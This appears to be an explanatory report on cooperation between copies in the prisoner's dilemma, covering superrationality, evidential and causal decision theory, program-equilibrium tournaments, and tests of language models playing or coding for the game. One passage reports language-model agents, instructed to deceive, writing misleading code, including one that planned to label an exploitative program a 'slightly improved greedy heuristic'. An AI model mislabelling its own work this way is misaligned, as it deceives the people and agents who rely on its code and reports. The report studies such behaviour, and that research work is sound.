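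The words "whichever move the program makes" are essential, because two unrelated programs that each defect 95% of the time will match in 90.5% of games, even though neither one's move is evidence about the other's. In general, the program should cooperate if 2 × P(C′ | C) is greater than 1 + 2 × P(C′ | D). This means the probability that the opponent cooperates must be higher by more than one half when the program cooperates than when it defects.

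### Superrationality, evidence and shared computations

People who accept this calculation defend it in different ways. Hofstadter's superrational players argue that if reasoning settles the right move, every rational player will find the same one. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* separates this argument from a similar one that doesn't mention rationality. In his version of Hofstadter's game, each of twenty players can either give every other player $2 or take $5, so everyone gets $38 if all give and $5 if all take. The organiser might tell the players that they are all rational, as Hofstadter's argument assumes, or only that they think alike about strange decision problems.

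Oesterheld prefers to argue from similarity, which he considers more rigorous and more widely applicable. This argument also covers near-copies. If one player has forgotten a childhood memory, or reads the instructions in a different typeface, the two players will still very probably make the same choice.

Evidential decision theorists need neither premise. They recommend the act that an agent would be happiest to learn it had performed. Similarity between agents matters only because it affects the probability of the other's choice given one's own. These probabilities are degrees of belief, which can differ from observed frequencies. As Oesterheld notes, if two similar agents made the same decision every time, their recorded choices would be uncorrelated, because neither ever varied. But someone who didn't yet know their decision could learn what both do by watching one of them.

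A third defence starts from the computation that the copies share. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky imagines one calculator on Mars and another on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Suppose we know exactly how each is built but haven't worked out the answer. In a standard causal diagram, our remaining uncertainty about the two displays should be independent, since we know everything that causes them. Yet if we learned that the Mars display shows 56,088, we would conclude that the Venus display does too.

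Yudkowsky therefore adds the unknown result of the multiplication to the diagram, as if it were a common cause of both displays. An agent should likewise treat its choice as setting the result of the computation it carries out, wherever that computation runs. If the result is C, both copies cooperate. *Functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, is based on the same idea.

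Evidential and timeless reasoning can lead to different choices when a choice is evidence of something that the agent's computation doesn't determine. In an example of Yudkowsky's that Oesterheld discusses, a gene causes both throat abscesses and a tendency to chew gum, and chewing gum protects against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die of abscesses. Among people without it, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers do.

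If 90% of chewers have the gene, compared with 10% of non-chewers, then about 81% of chewers and 20% of non-chewers die. Chewing gum is therefore evidence of a much higher risk of death, so a crude evidential reasoner would abstain. A timeless reasoner would chew, because its genes don't depend on any computation it performs.

Oesterheld thinks a careful evidential reasoner may chew too. The gene presumably works by giving people a craving. If someone instead chews because they read the medical study and calculated the risks, their choice is weak evidence that they have the gene. In the same way, a wet lawn is poor evidence of rain if the sprinkler has been on. This argument doesn't apply against an exact copy, because the copy does the same calculation.

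### The case for defecting

Causal decision theorists reject the calculation with p. In a version of their theory that Lewis published in 1981, an agent lists the possible ways in which the things it cares about depend causally on its act. If the copies are isolated, either the other copy will cooperate whatever the agent does, or it will defect whatever the agent does. The agent's act doesn't affect which of these is true, so the agent uses the same probabilities to evaluate both acts. Defecting is then one unit better, as it is for the simple utility maximiser.

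This argument is more careful than a simple appeal to dominance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal decision theory describes a student who reasons that he shouldn't study for an exam because the effort will be wasted whether he passes or fails. He is wrong because studying affects whether he passes. An isolated player can't influence what a copy does, so dominance does apply here. The entry calls cooperating "auspicious but not efficacious" because it is a sign that the copy will cooperate but doesn't cause the copy to do so.

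Causal decision theorists recommend defecting even when the replica is certain to make the same choice. Lewis held that an agent who cooperates with a perfect replica gets less than it could have, since the replica was going to cooperate anyway and defecting would have yielded 3. Cooperators get 2 each and defectors get only 1, but on this view that is because the situation rewards irrationality.

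Oesterheld disagrees with this view but reports that it is probably the more common one among philosophers. In a survey published in 2014, about 30% favoured the causal answer to Newcomb's problem and about 20% the evidential one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to give the causal answer.

### Could the program have got 3?

Both sides agree that the copies will make the same choice. They disagree about what would have happened if a program that cooperated had defected instead. Oesterheld points out that in a deterministic world, two exact copies in the same situation can't decide differently. To imagine one defecting alone, we have to imagine that its computer malfunctions or that the same code gives different results on the same input.

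Causal decision theorists are willing to imagine something like the malfunction, where one act changes and everything it doesn't influence stays the same. Yudkowsky would change the result of the computation, which changes both copies' outputs. A programmer's options are closer to what Yudkowsky imagines. Changing one copy changes the other, so no program gets a payoff of 3 against its exact copy.

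### Choosing in advance

Another reply is that causal reasoners would themselves choose to become cooperators if they could do so early enough. Oesterheld imagines a completely reliable being that tells an agent in the morning that it will copy the agent overnight and have it play against the copies the next day. The being also leaves the agent a manual on using self-hypnosis to commit to any action.

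An evidential reasoner can ignore the manual and cooperate when the time comes. A causal reasoner expects that it and all its copies will defect the next day, leaving it with a low payoff. But a change it makes to itself today will cause the same change in every copy. It therefore has an ordinary causal reason to make itself a cooperator.

A causal reasoner that learns about the game after being copied has no such reason to commit to cooperating, because the commitment would affect only itself. So causal reasoners with the same payoffs would cooperate or defect depending on whether they learned about the game before or after the copying. Yudkowsky describes such commitments as "an expensive retreat to second-best" and thinks an agent shouldn't need them.

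Causal decision theorists can accept most of this. The Stanford entry on their theory suggests that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition even though the act it leads to is irrational. So a causal decision theorist could submit CliqueBot and still hold that printing C is the wrong choice in each run considered by itself.

Choosing in advance doesn't always favour cooperators, though. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post described a game with payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0 in place of 3, 2, 1 and 0. You can enter either a causal or a timeless program, and the other programs are all timeless. They are told which kind you entered, but they aren't told whether they are facing your program or another timeless one, and each is equally likely.

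Suppose you enter the causal program. A timeless program calculates an expected payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, because half its possible opponents will cooperate too, and 1 from defecting, because then nobody cooperates. So it cooperates, your program defects, and you get 6. If you had entered a timeless program, everyone would have cooperated and you would have got 5.

Yudkowsky replied that the theory was meant for problems in which other agents respond to what an agent chooses, but here they respond to how its choice depends on theirs. The timeless programs might also remove the temptation by defecting whenever someone enters a causal program. But then each side is trying to commit before the other, and Yudkowsky said that who goes first was still an open question.

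### Agents that predict themselves

These arguments take the conditional probabilities as given. Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that work them out from experience. Their *embedded Bayesian agents* form hypotheses about whole universes. A universe, in this sense, is a complete description of how the agent and everything around it behave, including the other players. The agent starts with a prior probability for each universe. To choose between cooperating and defecting, it follows these steps:

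1. It supposes that it cooperates, and updates its beliefs as if it had seen itself do so. Universes in which it defects at this point lose probability.
2. It uses the updated beliefs to predict the opponent's move and its own payoff.
3. It does the same for defecting.
4. It takes the action with the higher expected payoff.

After the round, an agent that treats its own choice as evidence updates on its own action as well as on its opponent's. An ordinary Bayesian player learns about its opponent only from what it observes. In the repeated games that Meulemans and colleagues consider, no universe contains a causal link between moves in the same round. The agent's move is evidence about its opponent's only because the agent is uncertain which universe it is in.

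In one example, the agent gives probability α to its opponent being an exact copy, and the remaining probability to the opponent's strategy being an independent draw from the same pool as its own. The game repeats, but the agents care only about the current round, so they have no reason to build up goodwill.

Let c be the probability that a strategy from the pool cooperates in this round. If the agent cooperates, its opponent does so with probability α + (1 − α)c. If it defects, this probability is (1 − α)c. The difference is α, so the agent cooperates when α is above 1/2. This agrees with the threshold of 3/4, because if strangers cooperate half the time, an α of 1/2 makes the overall chance of a match 3/4.

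Now suppose two such agents really are copies, but each starts with an α of only 0.25. Suppose also that half of the strategies in the pool would defect in the first round, and half of those would defect again in the second. Both agents defect at first. Copies are certain to match, while strangers often differ, so each matching round raises the probability that the opponent is a copy:

| Round | Probability that the opponent is a copy | Move |
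|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | Defect |
| 2 | 40% | Defect |
| 3 | 57% | Cooperate |

From the third round on, both cooperate, and further matches only make them more confident.

This doesn't happen if the initial suspicion is too weak. Suppose α starts at 0.05 and 10% of the pool consists of strategies that always defect against a defector. After many rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the opponent is a copy levels off at about 34%, because two independent permanent defectors would produce the same record. The agents therefore defect forever, even though they are exact copies.

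### Subjective embedded equilibria

Meulemans and colleagues define an equilibrium for such agents. A set of strategies and beliefs is an *ε-subjective embedded equilibrium* if it meets two conditions:

- Each agent's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs, where the agent evaluates every action by the steps above.
- Each agent's beliefs about how play will go are within ε of the truth. This means that the probability it gives to any event is wrong by at most ε.

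Their theorem concerns a game that repeats forever, in which the agents know their own payoffs and see every move. The first assumption is again a grain of truth, which here means that each agent assigns every possible history at least some fixed fraction of its actual probability. The second is a *grain of uncertainty*, which means that an agent never assigns probability zero to any history or to any action of its own. Under these assumptions, for every ε above zero there is a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the agents' strategies and beliefs for the rest of the game form an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium.

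This resembles Kalai and Lehrer's result that ordinary Bayesian players eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium. But agents with linked beliefs can settle on cooperation even if they ignore all future rounds, in which case cooperating is never a Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma.

The theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation. The agents that start with α at 0.05 also reach a subjective embedded equilibrium, but both defect. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if agents also have to learn their payoffs, any combination of deterministic strategies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs, so the concept then rules out hardly anything. For example, an agent that expects a catastrophe if it ever defects could cooperate with DefectBot forever.

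They also define a stricter *embedded equilibrium*, in which all the agents use the same account of how their strategies depend on one another. A designer who trains a program against itself could supply such an account. Mutual cooperation between copies is an embedded equilibrium, and agents that share a prior over possible universes approach one in repeated games. But someone still has to justify the shared account or prior.

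### Does simplicity favour copies?

Meulemans and colleagues look for this justification in Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. They use a *Solomonoff prior*, which halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. If each agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two unrelated agents takes about 2,000 bits, but a universe with two copies takes little more than 1,000. The program can include the agent's code once and add an instruction to run it twice.

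A Solomonoff prior provably always links an agent to its environment, whichever programming language is used to measure the length of descriptions. For some agents and environments, the link is provably as strong as one likes.

This shows that perfectly independent beliefs are incompatible with such a prior, but it doesn't show that α is above 1/2. The prior gives the copy far more weight than any single unrelated opponent whose program is 1,000 bits long. But the agent has to weigh the copy against all other opponents together, including very short programs such as DefectBot. If "run the same code again" and "always defect" each take ten bits, simplicity gives no reason to prefer the copy. The lengths of these instructions depend heavily on the programming language. Meulemans and colleagues also describe the universes they construct for the proof as contrived.

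Direct evidence would usually matter more than Occam's razor. An agent that can read its opponent's code and see that it matches its own doesn't need Occam's razor to conclude that it faces a copy.

### What if the agent already knows what it will do?

An agent that is certain it will cooperate can't calculate what to expect from defecting. P(C′ | D) is the probability that the agent defects and its copy cooperates, divided by the probability that the agent defects. Both are zero, so P(C′ | D) is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, regard this as a basic obstacle for any agent that can predict its own behaviour.

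This small uncertainty avoids the problem at every finite time. But as an agent learns what it does, its uncertainty may shrink towards zero, and the result depends on how it shrinks. Suppose the agent thinks that both copies will cooperate with probability 1 − ε and that both will defect with probability ε. However small ε is, P(D′ | D) is 1, so defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth 2.

Suppose instead that the agent's remaining doubt is that each copy might independently defect by mistake, with probability ε. If the agent defects, its copy still almost certainly cooperates. Defecting is then worth nearly 3, so cooperating is no longer the best response.

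As ε goes to zero, both sets of beliefs approach the same certainty that the copies cooperate, so watching them cooperate can't show which set is right. Meulemans and colleagues therefore make beliefs about untaken actions a separate part of their exact definition of equilibrium. An agent can hold a damaging belief about an action because it never takes that action. This is a probabilistic analogue of the spurious counterfactuals that mislead proof-based maximisers.

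### Unlinked beliefs, near-copies and known moves

If the prior contains no link between an agent's choice and its copy's, self-prediction changes nothing. In the example with α, a starting value of zero stays at zero however many rounds the copies match, because Bayesian updating can't raise a probability of zero. Such agents defect in every round. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents with unlinked beliefs approach a Nash equilibrium, as Kalai and Lehrer's players do.

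Near-copies cause less trouble here than they did for CliqueBot, because only differences that affect the decision matter. An extra space in the code leaves p at 1 if the agent understands that the space makes no difference. But two programs of a million lines could differ in a single line, and if that line makes one of them defect against evidential reasoners, their moves won't match.

Oesterheld makes the same point about people. If you cooperate for superrational reasons, your choice gives you no evidence about what players who reject superrationality will do. A player also can't gain by making an exception for themselves. Dennis might like the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", but a player called Dana who reasons the same way will exempt Dana, so Dennis should expect everyone to defect.

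An evidential maximiser with accurate beliefs defects against both CooperateBot and DefectBot, since its own move is no evidence about theirs. It gets 3 against CooperateBot and 1 against DefectBot, and it gets 2 against its copy because both cooperate. If it overestimates p, it may cooperate with an opponent that defects and get 0.

Information about the opponent's move can also stop an evidential reasoner from cooperating. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who handles the players' replies in the donation game, has become nearly perfect at predicting them, and tells each player what the others will do. Once a player has this forecast, their own choice is no longer useful evidence about the others' choices, so an evidential reasoner defects even if the forecast is that everyone else will cooperate.

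This brings back the simple utility maximiser's problem when the agent plays against a copy. If a forecaster tells each copy what the other will do, the only forecast that can come true is that the other will defect.

Oesterheld answers that an agent should follow the policy it would have committed to before it heard the forecast. Two copies that do this cooperate whatever the forecaster tells them. He calls this feature *updatelessness*. It goes beyond treating one's choice as evidence, because the agent evaluates its policy as if it lacked information it now has.

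### Is self-prediction an extra ingredient?

Causal and evidential decision theorists both tell a program to choose the action with the highest expected utility, and disagree only about which probabilities it should use.

Self-prediction doesn't give the agent a new goal. When the agents of Meulemans and colleagues plan fully, they choose the move after which they expect the better outcome, and they don't use their forecast of their own next move to do so.

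An ordinary Bayesian agent could behave like the embedded agent if it had a suitable false belief. Meulemans and colleagues describe one that gives probability α to living in an environment that copies its moves. It starts cooperating with its copy under much the same conditions, but it does so because it thinks its cooperation causes the other player to cooperate. The embedded agent cooperates without this mistake about how the game works.

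An agent is right to take the link into account when predicting what will happen, because treating itself and its copy as independent gives probability to outcomes that can't occur. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that linked beliefs predict at least as well, on average, as the same beliefs with the link removed. But the average is over the linked prior, so this is reassuring only if that prior is reasonable.

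A causal decision theorist can agree that the copies will match and still ignore this when comparing actions. Meulemans and colleagues mention an agent of this kind, which updates on what it observes but not on the action it is considering. They prefer the evidential version partly because it allows new ways to reach cooperation, which won't persuade anyone who thinks cooperating is a mistake. Their other, practical reason is that current AI prediction models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily estimate the effects of interventions.

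Self-prediction is therefore a way of computing expected utility, and whether it is correct depends on what an action's expected utility means. If expected utility means what the agent should expect given that it takes the action, a maximiser that ignores the link to its copy has made an error. If it means what the action would bring about, a maximiser that defects has calculated correctly. Against an exact copy, the evidential calculation has a clear advantage for a programmer because it compares only payoffs that a program can get.

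## What happens when such programs and language models are actually tried?

In 2013, members of LessWrong held a one-shot prisoner's dilemma tournament for programs that could read each other's source code. Each entrant submitted a Scheme function that took the opponent's code as input and had ten seconds to return C (cooperate) or D (defect). Each of the 21 entries played one game against every other. The top three, with 39, 38 and 36 points, all ignored their opponent's code and chose at random, and the winner was more likely to defect than to cooperate.

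Reading the code of a program that chooses randomly does little to help an opponent predict its move. An opponent that simulates the program sees one random choice, and the program may choose differently in the real game.

The tournament couldn't test cooperation between copies, because each person could submit only one program, nobody could copy another entrant's code, and no program played itself. CliqueBot would therefore have defected in every game. Before the deadline, one participant suggested a looser check, in which a program would cooperate with any other whose first 117 characters matched its own. Another replied that somebody could keep those characters and still escape the rule, for instance with an instruction that redefines "true" as "false".

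Members of Manifold, a prediction-market site, later organised a tournament for programs of up to 240 characters. *Who will win the second installment of the Manifold iterated prisoner's dilemma* sets out the rules of a sequel, in which every bot plays itself as well as the others. This rewards a programmer whose bot cooperates with its copy. But the game is repeated, so a bot can sustain that cooperation by punishing past defections, without checking whether its opponent is a copy.

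### Which programs spread through a population?

Duclaux and colleagues used the outcomes they had proved to study populations of programs. Their main experiment has eight programs. Four are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. The other four test how the opponent treats simpler programs, and three of them come from the 2013 tournament.

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| TitForTatBot | Cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot |
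| DBot | Defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot, and otherwise cooperates |
| OBot | Cooperates if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent's simulated move |

The payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1, so mutual defection pays 0 instead of 1. Each player submits one of the eight programs or picks among several at random. The equilibria fall into three groups:

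- In one group, both players always cooperate and get 2 each.
- In another, which contains a single equilibrium, both cooperate in 11 out of 18 games and each averages 1.5. Each player submits CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time.
- In the last group, both always defect and get 0.

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit DupocBot at least one time in nine. If your opponent submits CooperateBot six times in nine, TitForTatBot twice and DupocBot once, DefectBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and nothing from the others, for an average of 2. OBot also averages 2, because it gets 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from exploiting TitForTatBot and nothing from DupocBot. A program that cooperates with all three gets 2 as well, so neither does better. If the opponent submitted DupocBot any less often, at least one of them would do better. With the payoffs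 used elsewhere in this report, a mixture of the same three programs needs DupocBot at least a quarter of the time.

An equilibrium can be stable but hard to reach, so Duclaux and colleagues also simulated 1,000 populations, each starting with random shares of the eight programs. Programs met at random, and a program's share grew whenever it earned more than average. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every one, with a final share between 15% and 100%. In 955 populations, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot also survived, because the programs that could exploit them had died out.

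DefectBot died out every time. A simple utility maximiser would have died out too, because it makes the same moves and these opponents would have treated it the same way. DupocBot's code doesn't maximise a payoff, but the population process selects programs with high payoffs, as a good designer would.

The result depends somewhat on which programs are available. Duclaux and colleagues added two "trolls", each of which cooperates with every program except one, which it identifies by its text. One troll defects against DupocBot but cooperates with DefectBot, which gives DefectBot an advantage. With the trolls included, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation, and most of the remaining populations were still defecting when the simulation ended. Adding CIMCIC and a related program, for a total of twelve, brought the figure back to 100%. CIMCIC treats the original eight programs exactly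 as DupocBot does, but its text is different, so the troll cooperates with it.

Two pairings among the original eight depend on the unsolved question of how long a proof of a failed search must be. Duclaux and colleagues assumed that such proofs don't fit within the programs' limits. If they do fit, 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation. In all these simulations the list of programs is fixed, so nobody can write a new program to exploit a successful one.

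### What if programs see only part of each other?

A player who can change a program's behaviour without changing what the opponent sees has no reason to cooperate. Suppose the opponent's program inspects only the first page of yours. You can keep that page, change the rest so that your program defects, and the opponent will respond as before. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always make such hidden changes, the program game has only the pure equilibrium outcomes of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

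They then varied how much information the eight programs had about their opponents. Instead of the opponent's code, each program received a list of probabilities for which of the eight it was facing. It worked out what it would do against each candidate and added up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. If the total reached a required level, called *caution*, it cooperated. A program with caution 0.8, for example, had to be at least 80% sure that it was facing a program it would cooperate with.

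*Transparency* is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the list removes. It is 0 if the list gives no information and 1 if it identifies the opponent. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium, in steps of 0.01. The list confuses programs that behave alike in one version and programs with similar code in the other.

| Caution | Similar behaviour confused | Similar code confused |
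|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Full cooperation becomes possible abruptly as transparency rises. With caution at 0.8 and similar behaviours confused with each other, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium above this threshold, but no population ended there. Below the threshold, populations almost always ended in defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled among four programs and both players cooperated in about 20% of games.

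With only partial information, DupocBot also loses its protection against exploitation, because it may prove that most of the candidates on its list would cooperate and then meet one that doesn't. The single threshold depends on the assumption about proofs of failed searches. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but cooperation can also appear at low transparency, disappear as transparency rises, and then return.

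### Cooperating on the basis of a similarity score

In 2023, Oesterheld and four colleagues studied an even simpler kind of partial information, a single number. Each player submits a rule, and both rules receive a reliable measure of how different they are from each other. Each rule then turns that number into a probability of cooperating. The difference between two copies is zero. A rule that also cooperates when the difference is small allows for minor variations, such as the extra space that makes CliqueBot defect. A player who switches to a rule that defects may increase the difference and so lose the other player's cooperation.

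This 2023 work on *similarity-based equilibrium* took the signal as given. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that it left open how to measure the similarity of real agents. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, make the question practical because many people use the same few models. Researchers have tested these models by having them write programs for the game and by having them play it themselves.

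### Language models that write the programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models understand such programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library and asked each model whether a given strategy would cooperate with CooperateBot in all ten rounds. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the code had no comments or meaningful class names. It was still right 84% of the time when random strings replaced nearly all the names, so it wasn't relying on labels like "TitForTat". But this prediction is easy because CooperateBot never reads its opponent, so the model doesn't have to reason about a program that is itself reasoning about its opponent.

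In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's main experiment, two agents based on the model Kimi-K2 wrote Python programs to play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program received the opponent's current code when it ran. After each match, the agents saw the results and each other's programs, then wrote new ones. Each series had ten matches, and each pairing played ten series. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some to deceive their opponents where that would help.

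Another language model, GPT-4o, classified the programs. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponent's previous program and occasionally copied parts of it. The deceptive agents tried most often to exploit a weakness, and only they regularly wrote misleading code. However, they did not score much better than their opponents. All three types generally did best against cooperative agents.

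The programs analysed their opponent's code most in the first match and much less after that. They also became simpler, as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat. Although they could read each other's code, the agents mostly came to rely on the record of past moves, which players of a single game don't have.

Tit for tat is also very common in the text that language models learn from. Partly for this reason, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner added the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting coins of two colours. A player gains a point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. In this game, the programs mostly became more complex. One deceptive agent studied its opponent's previous program and wrote a program that predicted the opponent's reply to each possible move, then chose the move that gave it the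 biggest lead. The agent planned to describe this in the code as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic".

The researchers also calculated which types of agent would spread if successful ones became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, the agents told only to maximise their score took over.

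In a separate test inspired by the 2023 work, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs. Two agents wrote their programs independently, and the programs played 20 rounds. Over ten runs, they cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, both cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

This may not be a solution to CliqueBot's fragility, because the agents' instructions suggested cooperating at first and falling back on a strategy such as tit for tat if the code analysis was inconclusive. Two programs that did only that would cooperate in every round without recognising any similarity. A single game, or a comparison with programs that couldn't see each other's code, would be a better test.

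### Language models told that they are alike

Kundu and colleagues used a single game, with the same payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 as here. They told each of nine models to maximise its own points and said that the other agent's decision-making was "X% similar" to its own, with X ranging from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. They explained to the models that this meant how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions in the same strategic problem. They also told them that each agent was independently maximising its own total and that both had the same information. They collected ten answers from each model at each level of similarity.

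When the prompt didn't mention similarity, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The scores had very different effects:

| Model | Response to a rising similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defect at 0%, always cooperate at 100% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects at every level |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then falls back to 0% |
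| GPT-4o | Mixes both moves at every level, with slowly rising cooperation |

The six models in the top row reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. Kundu and colleagues chose models partly to keep costs down, so the strongest models of 2026 might respond differently.

Another language model checked the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was important for every model at every level. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers, while concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. If the written reasoning is a fair guide, the models cooperated to increase their own payoffs rather than out of kindness to a similar agent.

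Models sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the fact that they faced a copy. At 100% similarity, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned in one answer that both players think identically and defection is dominant for both, so both will defect. A simple utility maximiser would reason the same way. Other models compared the payoffs of both cooperating and both defecting, as an evidential reasoner would.

### A scale from Nash equilibrium to exact copies

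Kundu and colleagues turned the second kind of reasoning into a definition of equilibrium. Suppose two players use the same strategy and one considers switching to another. The other player makes the same switch with probability b and otherwise keeps the original strategy. The shared strategy is a *b-similarity equilibrium* if no switch would raise the first player's expected payoff, calculated this way.

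When b is 0, the other player never follows, and the definition is the ordinary one for a Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. When b is 1, the other player always follows, as an exact copy would, so both must use whichever shared strategy gives them the highest payoff.

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose both players cooperate and one considers defecting. With probability b both end up defecting and get 1, and otherwise the defector gets 3. The expected payoff from defecting is b + 3(1 − b) = 3 − 2b, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation if b is above 1/2. Suppose instead that both defect and one considers cooperating. The expected payoff from cooperating is 2b, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection if b is above 1/2. So mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium of this kind when b is above 1/2, and mutual defection is the only one when b is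 below 1/2.

A similarity score of 60% therefore favours cooperation if it means the chance that the other player will follow a switch, where the threshold is 1/2, but defection if it means the chance that the two moves will match, where the threshold is 3/4. The models used both readings. In one answer, Gemini 3 Flash derived the threshold of 1/2, while Claude Haiku 4.5, given a score of 80%, treated it as the chance of a match and compared expected payoffs of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. This ambiguity may partly explain why different models switched between defecting and cooperating at different scores.

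Kundu and colleagues describe another game, resembling rock-paper-scissors, that has b-similarity equilibria when b is 0 or 1 but none for any value in between. They offer the concept as a description of how models choose, and leave open whether a rational agent should choose this way.

### Are the models calculating or imitating?

A model may cooperate with its copy because of the text it was trained on. People have written about Hofstadter's argument for decades, and a model could have picked up the idea that one cooperates with one's copy, much as it picked up tit for tat. Its written reasoning might then repeat a familiar argument that did not lead to the decision.

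Some of the results suggest calculation. Kundu and colleagues changed the game so that each player got 3 more whenever the other cooperated, which lowers the threshold for b from 50% to 20%. In this game and a more generous one, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B cooperated almost every time once the score reached between 10% and 30%. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10, which doesn't change the threshold, made no real difference. A model that had only learned to cooperate with similar agents would have no reason to respond to payoffs in this way. Gemini 3 Flash also switched more sharply, and closer to 50%, when it was set to reason for longer.

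Other results are harder to explain as calculation. Describing the players as "10% different" gives the same information as "90% similar", but when the description used difference, Gemma 4 31B cooperated only at 0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 always defected. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

Kundu and colleagues told the models that some similarity scores came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which are no evidence about how anyone will play. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated more as these scores rose. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised the scores as noise, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. An evidential reasoner would ignore such a score, so at least some of this cooperation is a response to the word "similar"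 and a high number.

Models cooperated much more with some similarity scores based on real behaviour than with others. When Kundu and colleagues measured how often five of the models agreed on moral dilemmas and told them the results, the models averaged 1.73 points in the prisoner's dilemma, where full cooperation earns 2 and mutual defection earns 1. They averaged only 1.02 when the scores came from a very hard exam, on which their answers differed widely. The average rose to 1.62 when each model read another's exam answers and explanations and judged for itself how similar they were. The models rated one another as much more alike than their answers were.

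Even two runs of one model may not be copies in the sense used here, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Kundu and colleagues left this randomness on. At a score of 80%, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time, so two independent runs with the same prompt would make the same move only 58% of the time.
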